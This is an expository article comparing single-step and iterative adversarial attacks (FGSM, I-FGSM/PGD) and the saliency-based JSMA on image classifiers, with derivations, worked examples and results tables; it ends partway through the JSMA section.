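# Iterative and saliency-based adversarial attacks (I-FGSM and JSMA) compared with single-step attacks on image classifiers

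## Adversarial examples and how a change to an image is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights on labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. In photographs, the change can be too small to see.

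An adversarial attack is a method for making such inputs, and three early attacks differ mainly in how they use the permitted change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts all the pixel values at once by the same small amount. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) takes many smaller steps within the same limit. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few selected pixels as much as possible. Researchers usually describe I-FGSM as stronger than FGSM, and JSMA as sparser. Both comparisons depend on how the change to an image is measured, and the usual measures do not agree.

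The definition of an adversarial example specifies a deliberate change because classifiers tolerate a good deal of random damage. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared random and deliberate changes to handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

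### Pixels, scores and gradients

A network receives a greyscale image of h by w pixels as a list of hw numbers. A colour image has 3hw numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every value to the range from 0 to 1. Image files commonly store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) use that scale in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. A change of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale equals a change of 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0 to 1 scale.

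The network uses these values to compute one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is the logit of class i. For example, if three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

The loss measures how badly a prediction fits the true label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class, J(x, y) = −log p(y | x). If the class with logit 2 is the true one, the loss is 0.41. If an attacker alters the image so that the logits 2 and 1 swap, the loss rises to 1.41 and the predicted label changes. But Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Raising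 the logit of 1 to 1.9 instead increases the loss to 0.71 but leaves the predicted label unchanged.

The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss changes as each number used to compute it changes. Training keeps the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry per pixel value. If the entry for a pixel value is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, computes both kinds of gradient, so anyone with a copy of the model can get the gradient with respect to the image with little computation.

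*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier attacks as using gradients to update the input, where training would update the parameters. The paper's own attack, JSMA, uses the gradients of the class outputs rather than the gradient of the loss. Either kind of gradient is reliable only near the image at which the attacker computed it, which is why an attacker might take many small steps instead of one large one.

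### What the attacker knows and wants

All three attacks need the model's weights and gradients, which makes them white-box attacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a stricter definition, in which a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Papernot and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the architecture and the weights. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients and can at most submit images and see the model's outputs.

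White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST says the main reason to make it is to test the worst case. White-box attacks are also useful to attackers without this access, who can train a substitute model, make adversarial examples on it, and try them on the real target, where they often still work.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand. FGSM and I-FGSM are untargeted in their basic forms and JSMA is targeted, so their published success rates are not directly comparable. How much this matters depends on the list of classes. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, includes several breeds of sled dog, and Kurakin and colleagues remark that an untargeted attack there may only make the model mistake one breed for another. The difficulty of a targeted attack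 also depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report separate figures for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

Researchers pose the attack as one of two optimisation problems. One of them sets a limit and asks for the most harmful change inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as

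max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y),

where x is the picture, y its true label, θ the weights, L the loss, δ the change, and S the set of changes open to the attacker. S usually contains every change up to some size ε, the perturbation budget. FGSM and I-FGSM are both attempts at this maximisation. Mądry and colleagues place it inside a larger problem, that of training a robust model: choose θ so that the average loss is as low as possible even after the attacker has picked the worst δ for each picture.

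The alternative drops the budget and asks for the smallest change that works. Szegedy and colleagues set out to minimise ‖r‖₂, the Euclidean size of a change r, subject to two conditions:

f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

Here f gives the class that the model outputs, l is the chosen wrong label and m is the number of pixel values. The condition on x + r keeps the result a valid image. The problem is too hard to solve exactly for most networks, so they minimised a weighted sum, c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS, and searched over the weight c. A larger c puts more weight on keeping the change small relative to reaching the target label. Papernot and colleagues start JSMA from the same problem but leave open how to measure the size of the change.

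*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, treats the two formulations as sides of one trade-off, since a more confident misclassification generally requires a larger change. For a fixed-budget attack, researchers usually report a success rate, the share of test images for which the attack finds an adversarial example of size ε or less. The remaining share is the robust accuracy at that budget, if images the model already misclassifies count as successes of size zero. For a smallest-change attack, they usually report the typical size of the change, often the median, which is the budget at which half the attempts succeed.

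A success rate at 8/255 therefore gives little information about the success rate at 4/255 or 16/255. Cinà and colleagues address this by plotting robust accuracy against ε, and by rerunning each fixed-budget attack to find the smallest ε at which it fools the model on a given image. With either formulation, a successful attack proves that a change of a certain size is enough to fool the model, but the attack may have missed a smaller one.

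### L0, L2 and L∞

Both formulations need a number for the size of a change. Three are in common use, and each starts from the differences between the original pixel values and the altered ones:

- L0 is the number of values that differ at all.
- L2 is the Euclidean distance: square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
- L∞ is the largest single difference.

Consider a greyscale image with 784 pixels, on the scale from 0 to 1, and two ways of altering it.

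| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | √(784 × 0.01) = 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 32 pixels by 1.0 | 32 | √(32 × 1) = 5.66 | 1.0 |

The faint change to the whole picture is smaller in L2 and L∞, but the concentrated change is smaller in L0, by a factor of more than 24, so which one alters the image less depends on the norm. A change of 0.1 everywhere is roughly what FGSM produces with ε = 0.1, and 32 pixels is close to the 4.02% of pixels that JSMA changed on average when Papernot and colleagues tried it on digits.

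L2 is a compromise between the other two measures and can be smaller for either kind of change. Seven pixels altered by 1.0 have an L2 of 2.65, which is less than the 2.8 of the faint change. L2 also depends on the size of the image. If every value changes by the same amount, L2 grows with the square root of the number of values, while L∞ stays the same. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 of 1.74 in a small colour image with 3,072 values, and twice that in an image with four times as many values. A pixel can change by a full 1.0 only if it starts at one end of the range, which is common in scanned digits but much less so in photographs.

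Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for L∞ from the precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards any difference below 1/255, so a classifier's output should not change when every value moves by less than that, however many values move. Strictly, this argument supports only changes smaller than 1/255. In their experiments on digits they allowed changes of up to 0.25, for a separate reason: those pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily. On photographs, Kurakin and colleagues kept to 16/255 (about 0.063) or less after an initial comparison of methods, because changes of that size look like slight noise if people notice them at all. A limit that is reasonable for digits may therefore be far too large for photographs.

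A limit on the number of changed pixels suits an attacker who can alter only part of an image. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their own setting with that of Sharif and colleagues, who printed patterned glasses frames to fool face recognition. The wearer can choose any colours for the frames but cannot change the rest of the face. Carlini and Wagner use all three norms and decline to say which is best, adding that none perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

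Papers differ in how they count changed pixels and in what they mean by "distortion", which can mislead a reader who compares them. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner normally count a pixel once if any of its three values differs, whereas a count of values can reach three for the same pixel. "Distortion" is more misleading because it can refer to entirely different measures. Szegedy and colleagues use it for L2 divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so their average of 0.065 for one small digit network corresponds to an L2 of about 1.8. Papernot and colleagues use it for the percentage of pixels changed. In the example above, the concentrated change has the larger distortion by the first measure (0.2, against 0.1 for the faint change) but the smaller by the second (4.1%, against 100%).

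### The image collections

Nearly all the results on these attacks come from three public datasets. The common version of MNIST, described in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each with 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 values. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. ImageNet contains more than 14 million labelled photographs, but most work uses the 1,000-class subset from its annual recognition challenge, whose history *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) recounts.

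Because ImageNet has so many classes, papers often report both top-1 and top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if the true class is the one with the model's highest confidence, while top-5 accuracy counts it as correct if the true class is among the five highest.

### The order of events

The idea of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. NIST traces early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on fooling the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation to find adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues showed that this method worked on deep networks for images.

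Their optimisation took so much computation that adversarial examples were hard to use in training at scale. Goodfellow and colleagues solved this problem in December 2014 with FGSM, which needs one gradient calculation per picture. In November 2015, Papernot and colleagues published JSMA, which was designed to alter only a small fraction of the pixels. Kurakin and colleagues introduced I-FGSM in July 2016, applying the FGSM step repeatedly and clipping the result to the budget after each step. Papernot and colleagues had called their approach "much more powerful" than the gradient descent techniques of earlier work, but that comparison did not include I-FGSM, which had not yet appeared.

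## One gradient step and many: FGSM and I-FGSM

FGSM and I-FGSM both try to solve the fixed-budget problem with an L∞ limit of ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Both attacks therefore use the gradient to find an approximate solution. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses the whole budget in a single step. I-FGSM takes a small step, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats.

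### Deriving FGSM

Close to an image x, a linear function approximates the loss:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g is the gradient of the loss at x, δ is the change and n is the number of pixel values. The attacker cannot alter J(x, y), so the task is to make the rest of the sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. The L∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so moving one value uses up none of the allowance for the others. The attacker can therefore maximise each term alone, by setting δᵢ to +ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. In one line,

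δ = ε · sign(g)

and each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|. The predicted gain in loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, as Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, also write it.

Suppose an image had only three values, with gradient (3, −0.5, 0.1), and ε were 0.1. FGSM would change the values by (+0.1, −0.1, +0.1), for a predicted gain of 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.36. The third value would move as far as the first but contribute a thirtieth as much to the gain. An attacker who moved each value in proportion to its gradient entry, with the same cap of 0.1, would gain about 0.31.

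The sign function in FGSM comes from the choice of norm. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, to first order, the best attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the gradient. FGSM uses an L∞ limit, whose dual norm is L1, and the best change shifts every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. L2 is its own dual, and the best change under an L2 limit is parallel to the gradient. Under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute gradient entry, and the best change alters only the corresponding pixel value, by the full amount allowed.

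FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly ε, except where the gradient is zero or where, in practice, the attacker clips the result to keep it a valid image. The permitted images form a box centred on the original, and FGSM moves the original to one of the box's 2ⁿ corners.

### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM from their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause them. Earlier researchers had suspected the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting.

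The argument behind FGSM starts with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one, the output grows by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals εmn for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. The L∞ size of the change stays at ε as n increases, but its effect on the output grows in proportion to n. For a digit image with 784 values, an average absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the output grows by about 3.9.

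Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude and each input moves up or down by ε at random, the typical change in output is εm√n, or 0.14 in this example, which is 28 times smaller. This fits the contrast that Szegedy and colleagues found between random and deliberate changes. The argument assumes that m stays fixed as n grows. Common ways of initialising a network make the weights smaller when a unit has more inputs, in proportion to 1/√n, and the effect of a deliberate change then grows in proportion to √n instead of n.

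For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the worst change in the box exactly. With labels y of +1 and −1, weights w and a constant b, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). FGSM lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε times the L1 norm of w, and no other change in the box lowers it further. Because the loss is curved, FGSM's linear estimate of the increase in loss is slightly off, but the loss always rises as the margin falls, so the corner FGSM picks is still the worst point. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

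Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that the argument about linear models also applies to deep networks, because designers deliberately keep these networks close to linear to make them easier to train. The widely used ReLU unit, for example, outputs its input unchanged if it is positive and zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success on several kinds of network as evidence for the hypothesis. In their best-known demonstration, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about one level on the 0 to 255 scale.

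FGSM's success is good evidence that the gradient gives a harmful direction, but weaker evidence that the loss is linear across the whole box of allowed perturbations. An attack only has to raise the loss enough to change the label, which can be much less than the linear prediction. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* reports that its first-order predictions closely match its experiments. But Kurakin and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier's accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly the same as ε rose from 2/255 to 32/255. If the loss had kept rising in proportion to ε, accuracy should have kept falling.

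### Aiming at the least likely class

FGSM pushes the image away from its true class without choosing where it should go. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss works out as

∇J(x, y) = Σ pⱼ (∇zⱼ − ∇zᵧ), summed over every class j other than y

where pⱼ is the probability of class j and zⱼ its logit. Each rival class counts in proportion to its current probability. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0, where the first class is the true one, the two rivals have weights of 0.24 and 0.09, so the step mostly favours the runner-up. On ImageNet the runner-up is often a near neighbour of the true class, which helps to explain the mix-ups between breeds of sled dog.

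A targeted version picks a wrong class and lowers the loss for that class instead. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the one-step form as

X_adv = X − ε · sign(∇J(X, y_target))

The minus sign appears because the attacker now wants to reduce the loss. For the target, they used either a random class or the class the model considers least likely for the original image. Targeting the least likely class is called the one-step least-likely-class method. It takes about as much computation as FGSM and doesn't require the true label. The task is also harder, because a well-trained classifier's least likely class usually looks very different from the true one.

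### I-FGSM step by step

Kurakin and colleagues described I-FGSM as a straightforward extension of FGSM. With images on the 0 to 255 scale, the algorithm is:

1. Set X₀ to the original image X.
2. Compute the gradient of J(X_N, y_true) at the current image X_N.
3. Add α · sign(gradient), where the step size α is smaller than ε.
4. Clip every value to the permitted range, and call the result X_{N+1}.
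5. Return to line 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Written as one formula, lines 2 to 4 are

X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N + α · sign(∇J(X_N, y_true)) }

The gradient in this formula belongs to the current image, whereas FGSM uses only the gradient at the original.

Clipping keeps each pixel value within ε of its value in the original image X, and between 0 and 255. With ε = 16, a value that starts at 100 can range from 84 to 116, while one that starts at 250 can range only from 234 to 255. Because the first limit is always measured from the original image, no value changes by more than ε in total, however many steps the attack takes.

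Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each step changes a pixel value by one level, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. This equals 1.25ε for budgets up to ε = 16 and ε + 4 for larger ones, which gives 10 steps at ε = 8, 20 at ε = 16 and 36 at ε = 32. They said they chose the number of steps heuristically, to let the image reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. At ε = 16 the attack needs 20 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

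A pixel value that moves the same way at every step reaches the edge of its allowed range after 16 of the 20 steps. The other four leave some room for changes of direction. If the gradient changes sign for two of the 20 steps, the value moves 18 steps one way and 2 the other, and still ends 16 levels from where it began. With three such steps, it ends 14 levels away.

Each of these steps still relies on a linear approximation, but over a much shorter distance. For a smooth loss, the error of this approximation grows with the square of the step's length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the same tendency in ReLU networks, whose loss is not smooth. A step one-sixteenth as long therefore has about 1/256 of the error, and sixteen of them together have about one-sixteenth of the error of the single large step.

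The iterative least-likely-class method applies the same procedure to the targeted step:

X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N − α · sign(∇J(X_N, y_LL)) }

The target y_LL is the class with the lowest probability on the original image, and it stays fixed across steps. Kurakin and colleagues used the same α and number of steps as for I-FGSM. They introduced the method to produce more interesting mistakes on ImageNet, such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

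### PGD: random starts and restarts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general optimisation method that takes a gradient step and then moves the result to the nearest permitted point. When the limit is on L∞, this move is the same as clipping, so I-FGSM is a form of PGD. Mądry and colleagues made this connection in 2017, and "PGD" in work on adversarial examples now usually means their version of the attack.

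PGD's main addition to I-FGSM is that it starts at a random point inside the box of allowed perturbations instead of at the original image. I-FGSM always gives the same result for a given image and model, whereas PGD can follow a different path on each run, so an attacker can restart it several times and keep the most harmful result. Each restart takes as much computation as the first run.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used steps of size 2/255 with ε = 8/255, taking 7 steps in training and up to 20 in testing. They restarted the attack when testing on MNIST but saw no need to do so during training, because each image is used many times with a new random start each time.

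PGD remains the usual reference attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as the standard benchmark for evaluating defences. Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses a typical recent configuration, with 20 steps of size 0.25ε, a random start and three restarts.

### When repeating the step helps

If the sign of every gradient entry stays the same throughout the box, I-FGSM moves each pixel value in one direction until it reaches the edge, ending at the same corner that FGSM reaches in one step. That corner maximizes the loss within the box, because the loss keeps rising as each value moves toward it. Constant signs are a weaker condition than linearity, since the gradient entries can still change in size.

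A loss with only two input values shows what can happen when the signs do change. Let the loss be

L(a, b) = a + 0.4b − 2ab

where a and b are the changes to the two values and neither may exceed 1 in size. Suppose the model misclassifies the input when the loss is above 1. The gradient is (1 − 2b, 0.4 − 2a), which at the starting point (0, 0) equals (1, 0.4).

Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a gain of 1.4. The actual loss there is 1 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.6, which is lower than the loss of 0 without any attack. I-FGSM with a step size of 0.25 takes the same direction at first but then turns:

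| Step | Point (a, b) | Loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.4) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.225 | (0.5, −0.1) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (1, −0.6) |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.025 | (1.5, −1.1) |

The second gradient entry turns negative after one step, so I-FGSM starts to lower b, and the loss crosses the threshold at step 3. If the attack continues, it reaches the corner (1, −1) at step 6, where the loss is 2.6, the highest in the box.

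A shorter FGSM step would not have worked either. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the loss peaks at 0.245, about a third of the way, which is far below 1. Repeating the step doesn't help if the steps are too long. With a step size of 1, the attack goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both gradient entries are negative, then back to (0, 0), and keeps alternating between the two points. This example needs many small steps. Researchers have also tried to steady the path with momentum, a running average of past gradients.

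Random starts matter here too. The corner (−1, 1) has a loss of 1.4, and an attack that reaches it stays there because every small permitted move lowers the loss. A run that starts at (−0.5, 0.8) ends at that corner, while the run from (0, 0) reaches the one with the higher loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much gradients turn in a real network, using the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear in the box and close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. They tracked it while training a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε = 8/255. For roughly the first 20 passes through the training data, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% higher than under FGSM. Then the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass, and FGSM no longer found most of the adversarial examples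 that PGD found.

Durgule compared the gradients at successive PGD steps, using small networks and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images in the same format as MNIST. With ε = 0.1, the average cosine at the first step was 0.76 in a network trained on adversarial examples of that size, and only 0.20 in one trained with ε = 0.2. A network with ordinary training mostly failed at the first step, before any later gradient could matter. Later steps mattered for the adversarially trained networks, but on an undefended model they may add little to the number of images misclassified at a large perturbation budget.

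Researchers disagree somewhat about what FGSM gets wrong. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) points to its fixed step size, which leaves the rest of the box of allowed perturbations unexplored. Kim and colleagues found that this is clearly the problem in some networks trained on single-step examples. These networks classified some images correctly after the full FGSM step but wrongly after a shorter step in the same direction.

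An experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggests that the choice of corner usually matters more. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples after pushing every change out to exactly +ε or −ε, so all the training examples lay at corners of the box. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% with ordinary PGD examples, while networks trained on FGSM examples ended at 0%. FGSM examples also lie at corners, so PGD did better because it found better corners. The experiment tested which examples are useful for training, so it is only indirect evidence about the attack itself. In the two-variable loss, the corner is bad and the direction also fails at every length.

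### When I-FGSM is the weaker attack

I-FGSM starts at the original image and changes each pixel value by at most α per step, so after N steps no value has changed by more than Nα. If Nα is less than ε, I-FGSM effectively has a smaller budget than FGSM and can easily perform worse in a comparison.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into this problem with tabular data rather than images. They attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions from 43 numerical features of network traffic, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In their earlier work, PGD had been weaker than FGSM, and reviewers asked why. So they varied the step size, with the number of steps fixed at 10, and averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, where a lower average means a stronger attack.

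| Attack | Farthest possible movement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD was weaker than FGSM in all three versions whose steps could not add up to the largest budget, and stronger in the other two. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the weaker results to repeated clipping and regard them as specific to normalised tabular data. A simpler explanation is that ten steps of 0.01 can change a value by at most 0.10, a third of the 0.30 budget. Clipping does not weaken the attack, because it only moves a value that overshoots the edge of the allowed range back to that edge. This explanation does not depend on the data being tabular, so using too few steps of that size should also weaken an attack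 on images.

They recommend setting the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. That lets each value just reach the edge, but only if it never changes direction. Most settings in the image literature allow more than this:

| Attack | Budget ε | Step size | Steps | Steps × step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, Kurakin and colleagues | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | 1.25ε |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
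| PGD on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 or 20 | 1.75ε or 5ε |
| PGD, Durgule | 0.1 or 0.2 | 0.25ε | 20 | 5ε |
| PGD, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 1/255 to 16/255 | 0.25ε | 50 | 12.5ε |

A random start raises the required travel to 2ε, because a value may start at one edge of the box and need to reach the other. With the MNIST settings of Mądry and colleagues, a value can travel 0.40, but the box is 0.60 wide. About a third of the values would start too far from the upper edge to reach it, and another third too far from the lower edge. The more recent settings allow more than enough travel.

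### How good is the best point that PGD finds?

Even with enough steps of a sensible size, PGD might stop at a poor local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss but the loss is much higher elsewhere in the box. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples. For each of a few test images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the box and ran it from each point until the loss levelled off.

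The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as randomly chosen points in the box, and the changes were nearly at right angles to one another. But the final losses for a given image were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. The loss dipped between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point. On this evidence, the box contains many separate maxima of about the same height, and it matters little which one an attack finds.

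Some of the harmful changes went against the original gradient, so the linear approximation predicted a lower loss. In the two-variable example, the predicted change at the corner (−1, 1) is −0.6, but the actual loss there is 1.4. FGSM cannot find such a point because it always chooses the corner with the highest predicted gain.

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, will find much better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack. They compared this to modern cryptography, where systems need to be secure against attackers with limited computing power rather than every conceivable attacker. They conceded that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find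 them.

The restarts are limited evidence for the conjecture. All 100,000 runs used PGD, so they show only that PGD reaches similar results from different starting points. A different first-order method might do better on the same image. The conjecture also depends on the loss surface looking much the same in other networks, which isn't true of all of them.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested networks trained with a penalty on the logits, a proposed defence that required less computation than adversarial training. For some images, the final loss varied widely across 10,000 restarts of PGD, and only a good starting point led to an adversarial example. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images with ε = 0.3 for a network trained with a penalty on large logits and one trained on PGD examples.

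| PGD settings | Logit penalty | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01, one start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, one start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 restarts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

The first row uses the same step size and number of steps as Mądry and colleagues, who developed those settings for networks with PGD training. On the PGD-trained network, the results were fairly close to those of the strongest attack, but the other network appeared far more robust than it was. The attack in the last row required two million gradient computations per image.

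The larger steps here each covered two-thirds of the budget, and they worked better than small ones on a loss surface with many local maxima. In the two-variable example, though, large steps made the attack fail. Because no single step size suits every network, Mosbach and colleagues advise evaluators to search over step sizes and numbers of steps and to use many restarts. Later attacks reduce this work by setting the step size automatically.

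## Choosing a few pixels: JSMA

JSMA makes large changes to as few pixels as it can, while FGSM and I-FGSM spread a small change over the whole image. It ranks the pixels by their effect on the output, moves the top-ranked ones to an extreme of the pixel range, and then ranks the rest again.

### The forward derivative

Papernot and colleagues base this ranking on what they call the forward derivative. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input, which mathematicians call the Jacobian. For a network F with M inputs and N outputs, it is

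∇F(X) = [∂Fⱼ(X)/∂xᵢ], for i from 1 to M and j from 1 to N

An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs and 10 outputs, so its Jacobian matrix has 7,840 entries. Each entry measures how fast one class's output changes as one pixel gets brighter.

The gradient of the loss has only 784 entries, because the loss combines all ten outputs into one number. It is a weighted sum of the logits' derivatives, so one can compute it from the forward derivative of the logits, but not the reverse. Backpropagation gives the loss gradient in one backward pass, but it needs a separate pass for each class to build the whole forward derivative matrix. Papernot and colleagues instead apply the chain rule forwards, from the first hidden layer to the output, which is why they call the result the forward derivative.

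They illustrate the idea with a tiny network that has two inputs and one output, trained to compute the logical AND of its inputs after rounding. It should output 1 only if both inputs round to 1. At (1, 0.37) it outputs 0.11, which is correct, but at (1, 0.43) it outputs 0.95, although 0.43 still rounds to 0. The derivative with respect to the second input spikes in this region and is small wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker who computes it can tell that a small change can push an input near (1, 0.4) over the boundary, but not an input near (1, 0).

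### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each pixel a single score for its influence on a class. Researchers first used such maps to visualise what a classifier responds to, and Papernot and colleagues adapted them for attacks. Write aᵢ for the derivative of the target class's output with respect to pixel i, and bᵢ for the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The score for target class t is then

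S(X, t)[i] = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise

The two conditions rule out a pixel if brightening it would lower the target's output or raise the sum of the other outputs. Multiplying the sizes of the two effects favours pixels where both are large. A pixel with a = 3 and b = −3 scores 9, while one with a = 5.9 and b = −0.1 scores 0.59.

An attacker can also darken pixels, using a map that reverses both conditions. A pixel qualifies if aᵢ is negative and bᵢ is positive, and its score is |aᵢ| · bᵢ.

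The outputs in these formulas can be probabilities or logits. Papernot and colleagues used logits in their experiments because the softmax function produces extreme derivatives that made the maps less accurate. Carlini and Wagner call the logit version JSMA-Z and the softmax version JSMA-F.

The choice matters because the formula simplifies when the outputs are probabilities. Probabilities always sum to 1, so any increase for the target class is matched by an equal total decrease for the others. This makes bᵢ equal to −aᵢ, the two conditions become one, and the score is just aᵢ². The derivative of a probability is also that probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the score ranks the pixels in the same order as the loss gradient for the target class would. JSMA-F therefore uses the same information as a targeted FGSM step and differs only in applying it to a few pixels. Only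 JSMA-Z uses information that the loss gradient omits.

Implementations of JSMA also vary. In the GitHub discussion *Some question about computing the adversarial saliency map in JSMA attack*, one contributor suspects that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's version ignores the derivatives of all classes except the target. This would leave the pixel ranking unchanged if the derivatives were of probabilities, but would make it a different attack if they were of logits.

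### Why the attack scores pairs

With logits, few single pixels meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues therefore score pairs, adding up the derivatives of the two pixels before applying the conditions, so that one pixel can make up for a small flaw in the other. Their example has two pixels that both fail alone:

| Pixels changed | Effect on the target | Effect on all other classes | Score |
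|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

Pixel 1 raises the target class a lot but fails because it also slightly raises the other classes. Pixel 2 lowers the other classes a lot but also slightly lowers the target. Together they meet both conditions and get a high score.

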